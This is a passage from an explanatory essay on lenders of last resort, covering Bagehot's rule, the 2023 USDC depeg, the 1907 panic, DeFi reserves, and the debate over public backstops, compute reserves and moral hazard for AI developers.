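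Financial regulators may eventually test the effects of AI more directly. QA Financial's *Standard Chartered legal head flags urgent push for AI stress testing* reports that Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, told MPs that AI-specific stress tests could be "extremely valuable" and suggested adding AI scenarios to system-wide market tests. Such a test might simulate many trading programs making the same mistake at once. It too would protect markets, so a hospital that relied on the same model would have to run its own test.

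## What is missing without a lender of last resort

A bank with sound loans can still fail if too many depositors want their money on the same day. Walter Bagehot, the editor of *The Economist*, described in *Lombard Street* (1873) how a central bank should respond. The usual summary of his rule is that the central bank should lend freely, at a high interest rate and on good collateral, to solvent firms.

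Lending freely convinces depositors that their bank will not run out of money. A high interest rate deters banks that could borrow elsewhere and encourages the others to repay once the panic is over. Collateral protects the central bank if a borrower fails. Insolvent banks get nothing, because a loan would only give some depositors time to withdraw their money before the rest took the loss.

### How a promise can stop a run

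The bank in the earlier example has $10 million of cash, $90 million of sound loans and $92 million of deposits. If it had to sell all its loans quickly at 60 cents on the dollar, it would have only $64 million for its depositors. The last in the queue would get nothing, so every depositor has a reason to run, even one who knows the loans are good.

Now suppose a central bank promises to lend 95 cents against each dollar of loans. The bank could raise $85.5 million this way. With its cash, it would have $95.5 million, which is more than it owes, so no depositor gains by withdrawing first. If depositors believe the promise, they leave their money in the bank, and the central bank may never have to lend anything.

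A private lender with $50 million could not stop the same run. The bank could borrow the $50 million and sell its remaining loans, but it would have only about $82 million. Depositors could work this out and would run anyway. A central bank can make a more credible promise because it can create as much of its own currency as it needs. In 2012 the European Central Bank (ECB) promised to buy the bonds of eurozone governments in difficulty, on certain conditions. Spain's and Italy's borrowing costs fell sharply, even though the ECB never bought a bond under that programme.

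The hardest part of Bagehot's rule is deciding who is solvent. The bank above is solvent if its loans are worth more than about 91 cents on the dollar and insolvent if they are worth less, and in a panic nobody has time to check. A stress test does much of this work in advance by sorting firms into groups that need different help:

| Condition of the firm | What it needs | Who usually provides it |
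|---|---|---|
| Enough capital but too little cash | A loan | The central bank |
| Too little capital, but a business worth keeping | New capital | Investors, or the government if they refuse |
| Debts larger than its assets, and no willing investors | Closure | A deposit insurer or a bankruptcy court |

Without a lender of last resort, a firm in the first row can pass the test and still fail.

A lender of last resort can also mistake an insolvent firm for one that is only short of cash. The Federal Reserve took over assets of Bear Stearns, an investment bank, in 2008 and needed more than a decade to sell them. The Fed earned about 1% a year, less than inflation, according to Matthew Scherer's *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, published by the Open Markets Institute. The study argues that a cash shortage lasting a decade is really insolvency.

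### The fall of USDC in March 2023

On 8 March 2023 Silicon Valley Bank, the 16th-largest American bank, announced that it had lost $1.8 billion on a sale of bonds and needed $2.25 billion of new capital, according to *Stablecoins and the Emerging Hybrid Monetary Ecosystems* (2025). Insurance covered only about 6% of its deposits. The bank failed two days after the announcement. Circle, which issues USDC, then disclosed that it had $3.3 billion there, about 8% of USDC's reserves.

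USDC fell to $0.87 on 11 March, according to *A Risk Mitigation Model of Monetary Ecosystem with Stablecoins* (2025). Circle's reserves outside the bank came to about 92 cents per token, so USDC was trading below what it would have been worth if Circle had lost its entire deposit. But it was a Saturday, so American banks were closed, and Circle redeemed tokens directly only for verified institutions. Everyone else had to find a buyer, and buyers wanted a discount for the wait and the risk of more bad news.

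DAI, which had more than half its reserves in USDC, fell to about $0.90. USDT had no reserves at the bank, and its price rose to $1.01 or $1.02 as people looked for somewhere safer.

*Tracing Stablecoin Contagion during the USDC Depeg after the Silicon Valley Bank* (Sankaewtong, Kitzler and colleagues, 2026) used Ethereum records to study how eight tokens changed hands in the month USDC lost its peg. The number of transactions and active accounts jumped for USDC, DAI and two other stablecoins linked to USDC (FRAX and USDP). For USDT, wrapped bitcoin and wrapped ether, people mostly moved larger amounts rather than trading more often. BUSD, another dollar stablecoin, showed no clear response to the fall in USDC's price.

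They also measured how closely the tokens' trading rose and fell together. The measure treats each token's cycle of activity as the hand of a clock and averages the hands. The average has a length of 1 if they all point the same way and close to 0 if they point in all directions. It reached one of its highest values of the month during the crisis, and the rise remained when the researchers left out selected tokens. This is weak evidence of contagion, because traders reacting to the same news would also act at the same time.

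The researchers also followed 1,359 accounts that used USDC around the time of the crisis. When USDC's price fell, more of these accounts switched to using mainly USDT a day later. There was no such link for switching to wrapped ether or becoming inactive. Some accounts moved from USDT to USDC, perhaps to buy it at a discount. The researchers tested six kinds of move at four time lags and found four significant results out of 24, when chance alone would produce about one. The accounts were also a tiny share of USDC's users, so the general direction is more believable than the exact timing.

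Records from Austrian crypto companies are consistent with this. *Stablecoin Integration and Stress Transmission Through Crypto-Asset Service Providers* (2026) reports unusually many small deposits of USDC with these companies on 9 and 11 March, and large withdrawals of USDC by institutions on 11 March. The small holders were probably trying to sell, and the institutions probably planned to redeem their tokens with Circle, but the data do not include what either group did next.

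On 12 March the American authorities guaranteed all deposits at Silicon Valley Bank, including the uninsured ones. Circle's $3.3 billion was safe, and the stablecoins began to recover.

The guarantee was closer to deposit insurance granted after the event than to Bagehot's rule, because the bank had already failed. The Federal Reserve also offered other banks loans of up to a year against government bonds, which it counted at face value even if their market price was lower. None of this money went to Circle or to a DeFi protocol. USDC benefited because the institution that put it at risk happened to be a bank. When Aave's depositors rushed to withdraw in April 2026, there was no bank to guarantee, and the DeFi United coalition had to collect donations.

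The Open Markets Institute criticises the guarantee as a gift to rich depositors. It argues that there was no real risk of contagion, since the four American banks that failed that spring had only 2.5% of the market. The fall of USDC and DAI is some evidence against this, although in that case the losses spread to tokens rather than to other banks.

### Private rescues in 1907

Before the United States had a central bank, its bankers sometimes had to stop panics themselves. In October 1907, depositors ran on the Knickerbocker Trust Company in New York after learning that its president had links to a failed scheme to corner a copper company's shares. The trust company paid out about $8 million in a few hours and then closed.

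During the Panic of 1907, the banker J. P. Morgan declined to save the Knickerbocker Trust Company because his examiners could not judge its books in time. When the run moved to the Trust Company of America, his examiners worked through the night on what was in effect a solvency test and concluded that the company was sound. Morgan and other bankers then lent it money.

The New York Clearing House, an association through which banks settled their debts to one another, also issued certificates to members that pledged securities. The certificates were usually worth up to 75% of the securities' value, and other members accepted them instead of cash. A bank that owed other members $5 million could pay them in certificates and keep $5 million of cash for its depositors. The members shared any losses on the certificates.

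These rescues had serious limits. Most trust companies were not members of the Clearing House, so the firms in most trouble could not use its certificates. Depositors wanted cash, which the Clearing House could not print, and many banks restricted withdrawals until the end of the year. Morgan needed help too, including about $25 million that the Treasury deposited in New York banks. He also had interests of his own. During the panic, U.S. Steel, which he had organised, bought a major competitor from owners who badly needed money. Congress created the Federal Reserve six years later, partly to avoid depending on one rich man in the next crisis.

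### Protocol reserves and insurance

A DeFi protocol can set money aside before a crisis. *Bottlenecked* (Chitra, Schneider and Thogiti, 2026) calls this money junior capital, because it takes losses before depositors do, and calculates how much a protocol needs.

In their example, seven types of borrower can each ask for up to one unit of money, but never more than three units between them. Seven lending accounts supply it. If one type's collateral turns out to be worthless, as rsETH's partly did, those borrowers can take everything in the accounts open to them:

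| Who can borrow from which accounts | Money for lending | Most that one failure can take | Total capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each type has its own account | 7 | 1 | 8 |
| Every type can use every account | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Each type can use three accounts | 3.5 | 1.5 | 5 |

Separate accounts limit the damage but leave a lot of money idle, while shared accounts leave less idle but do less to limit the damage. A design that mixes the two needs the least capital overall. The extra cost of purely separate or purely shared accounts rises in proportion to the number of borrower types. The extra cost of the mixed design rises with the square root of that number, so it would roughly double with four times as many types.

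The savings were smaller with data from the Morpho protocol, where separate accounts were already close to the minimum. Chitra works for Gauntlet, which sells risk management to lending protocols, so the company has an interest in better designs. The example also covers only one failure at a time and assumes that the junior capital cannot leave, although money in Aave's Umbrella fund can.

A larger reserve would not have stopped the run on Aave's stablecoin pools either, because a reserve of junior capital covers bad debts, and those pools were short of cash. To pay every depositor at once, a protocol would need to hold as much cash as it had lent, which would make lending pointless.

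Insurance works best when customers have losses at different times. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance per year of losing $1 million. If their losses are unrelated, the insurer expects to pay $10 million a year, and its payouts will exceed $20 million less than once in 500 years. If all the losses come from a fault in one AI model, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. The average is still $10 million a year, but the insurer would need 100 times that amount in reserve.

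*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. It finds that insurers are covering some types of AI risk and excluding others. Of the risks outside ordinary insurance, it classes only dependence on a few underlying models as truly new. The paper relies mostly on public descriptions of the products, which may overstate what the contracts cover. Even good cover would pay out slowly, since an insurer has to assess a claim before paying it and a run can be over in two days.

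### The argument over a federal backstop

On 5 November 2025 Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, suggested that the government could help pay for AI infrastructure. It could "backstop the guarantee that allows the financing to happen", she said, according to a Bloomberg story carried by The Edge Singapore. A guarantee on new debt differs from a lender of last resort because it is a subsidy from the first day, as it lowers the interest rate. On $100 billion of debt, each percentage point saved is worth $1 billion a year, even if the government never pays out.

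Friar soon withdrew the remark. *OpenAI Floats Federal Support for AI Infrastructure* (Wheeler, 2025) quotes her clarification that both the private sector and the government had to play their part in building industrial capacity. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company did not want guarantees for its data centres. "If we screw up and can't fix it, we should fail," he added, according to The Standard's *OpenAI boss calls on governments to build AI infrastructure*.

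David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, promised that there would be no federal bailout. He wrote that America had at least five major developers and that if one failed, others would take its place. Unnamed officials said the administration was not considering a backstop, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025). But a few weeks later Sacks wrote that AI investment accounted for half of economic growth and that a reversal "would risk recession".

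His two statements are hard to reconcile. If one developer is hurt by its own mistake, the others can take over, but they can't if weak demand or a shared flaw hurts all five. Investors might reasonably conclude that the government would let one developer fail but not the whole industry.

Senator Elizabeth Warren noted in a letter (Senate Banking Committee, 2025) that OpenAI had already asked for wider tax credits and for loan guarantees or grants. She suspected that the company was deliberately entangling itself with the economy so that the government would have no choice but to step in.

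According to minutes from the New York Fed (2026), members of an advisory panel discussed in May 2026 whether any of the large technology companies investing in AI could come to seem "too important to fail". The Star reported that in August Jeff Schmid, president of the Kansas City Fed, asked whether AI was "becoming another too big to fail". He worried about chains of contracts linking data centres, energy companies and the towns around them. Mary Daly of the San Francisco Fed was somewhat less worried, because many of the announced projects did not physically exist yet.

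The Open Markets Institute makes the fullest case against a bailout. It argues that AI companies differ from banks because people don't keep their wages in them. A bankruptcy court that froze a large bank's assets for months could stop thousands of firms from paying their bills. A solvent AI developer that is short of cash can instead use Chapter 11, the part of American bankruptcy law that lets a company keep operating while it renegotiates its debts. AI developers also employ relatively few people. OpenAI had about 4,000 employees, compared with 242,000 at General Motors in 2008.

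This argument is mostly convincing. The study also says AI has little economic value, which looks wrong now that Anthropic earns $17 billion in a quarter, but the comparison with banks doesn't depend on that claim. A more important weakness is that Chapter 11 protects the developer from its creditors but doesn't prevent their losses. If the developer cancelled a ten-year computing contract, a small cloud company could still fail. Customers and staff might also leave the developer during the months in court.

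Some public support may arrive without any decision to rescue AI. Dayen (2026), in *The AI Bailout Could Be Baked Into the AI Bubble*, notes that private equity firms with AI investments also own life insurers. If a life insurer fails, state guaranty funds pay its policyholders, normally up to a limit. Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer (2026), in *How Congress’s Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, argue that a permitting bill before Congress is another hidden form of help. But not every law that helps an industry is a bailout, and a faster permit would not help a company that cannot pay its debts this month.

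### Money, chips and safe models

A central bank could help most if a developer were sound but could not borrow. Kevin Warsh, the Fed's chairman, told a Senate hearing that if AI companies disappointed investors, capital markets "would dry up for them", according to Senator Warnock's office. American law lets the Fed lend to companies other than banks in an emergency with the Treasury's approval, but since 2010 only through programmes open to many firms. The Fed's rules define that as at least five, and there are barely that many American frontier developers.

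Lending works less well if the shortage is of compute, because nobody can build a data centre in the minutes it takes a central bank to create money. In the earlier example with three developers, supplier P failed and left developers X and Y 65 units short in total. If the Fed lent X enough to buy all 25 spare units, X would have 55 units instead of 49.4 and Y would have 80 instead of 85.6. The loan would help X outbid Y, but the total shortage would still be 65 units.

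Chips are also poor collateral. Open Markets Institute notes that AI chips physically last less than ten years, and much less under heavy use, while railway tracks last for decades. New designs make them obsolete sooner still. Suppose a lender advances $70 against chips worth $100, the chips lose 30% of their value each year, and unpaid interest builds up at 5%:

| Years after the loan | Value of the chips | Amount owed |
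|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 | $70 |
| 1 | $70 | $73.50 |
| 2 | $49 | $77.20 |
| 3 | $34.30 | $81.00 |

Within a year, the loan exceeds the value of the chips. For the chips to cover the loan for two years without repayments, the lender could advance only about $44. The 30% is an assumption, and chips may hold their value well while demand exceeds supply. But a developer is most likely to need the loan when demand is weak. The Fed could value bonds at face value in 2023 because the government was going to repay them in full, but chips have no face value that anyone has promised to repay.

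A loan lasting a few weeks would avoid most of this problem. It would suit a developer waiting for a large payment, but not one whose revenue had stopped growing.

Finally, a loan would not by itself make an unsafe model safe. A developer could use the money to retrain the model, but customers would be exposed to the flaw until the retraining succeeded. The loan might even do harm if it helped the developer keep selling the model in the meantime. A loan that required the developer to withdraw the model could be useful, because it would reduce the financial pressure to keep selling it. Customers would still need a safe replacement, which a central bank could not provide.

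### Public compute and supplier guarantees

If money is the wrong thing to lend, a government could keep a reserve of compute. Altman supported a national compute reserve in November 2025, but said it should benefit the government rather than private companies, according to PC Gamer. In a letter to congressional leaders, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, compared such a reserve to the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, the government's emergency oil supply (Lehane, 2026). He argued that the government has to secure compute in advance because models improve within months, while new compute takes much longer to build. He gave the example of researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory, who could run OpenAI's o3 model because they already had a suitable supercomputer.

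OpenAI sells its models to the government, so it would gain from this plan. The reserve would also be for national security work, and a secure government site could not easily take over ordinary customers. Canada has promised 500 megawatts of computing capacity, partly for smaller start-ups that larger buyers are crowding out (Nichols, 2026, *Canadian tech sees promise in federal government’s 500-MW sovereign AI compute pledge*). But if start-ups use all of it, none will be left for an emergency. In the United States, technology companies have helped the government by giving $2.4 billion of AI tools and computing credits to one of its research programmes (Wilkinson, 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*).

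A reserve for developers would have to be large. In the example, covering P's failure would take 65 units, more than a fifth of the 300 that the three developers use, and covering R's would take 115. The reserve would also be expensive to leave idle, because chips, unlike stored oil, lose value as they age. At the same 30% a year, a reserve with $10 billion of chips would lose $3 billion of value in its first year, whether or not anyone used it.

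A better plan would be for the government to use the chips for research that can wait, and hand them over to developers in an emergency. It could follow most of Bagehot's rule by charging a high price and serving only developers whose models had passed a safety test. The plan would work only if the developers had already tested their software on those chips. Cloud companies could also copy the Clearing House by agreeing in advance to take one another's customers. Like the Clearing House's members, they would have little to share if most of them were in trouble at once.

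Supplier guarantees such as Nvidia's already exist and are faster to arrange. They can protect a builder's lenders from losses, and a supplier may rescue a customer out of the same self-interest that made Morgan's rescues possible. But they provide money rather than compute, and they are least dependable in a slump that also hits the supplier.

### Does support reward risk-taking?

The strongest reason to refuse all such support is moral hazard. Suppose a developer can sign a contract with an even chance of gaining $10 billion or losing $14 billion. It would lose $2 billion on average, so it should decline. If it expects the government to cover any loss beyond $4 billion, it can expect an average gain of $3 billion, while taxpayers would lose an average of $5 billion.

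The Revolving Door Project's *RDP Calls for Closing the Door to Any Possibility of AI Bailout* (2026) urges Democrats to rule out public money for the AI industry under any circumstances. If developers and lenders believed such a promise, they would take fewer risks. But politicians may break it once the alternative is a deep recession. Lenders who expect that will ignore the promise, and the government will enter the crisis without a plan.

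Governments limit moral hazard among banks by requiring them to hold capital, submit to inspections and pay for deposit insurance in return for being able to borrow in a panic. AI developers have no such arrangement. Giving them a lender of last resort without similar duties would therefore expose the public to the cost of rescues without these limits on moral hazard.

Who gets the help also matters. Silicon Valley Bank's shareholders lost their investment in 2023, while its depositors got their money back. A government could treat a failed AI developer similarly, paying to keep its models running for a few months for hospitals and other essential users while its shareholders and lenders took their losses. This would give investors little reason to take more risk. Customers would have somewhat less reason to arrange a backup, unless the government required one as a condition of the help.
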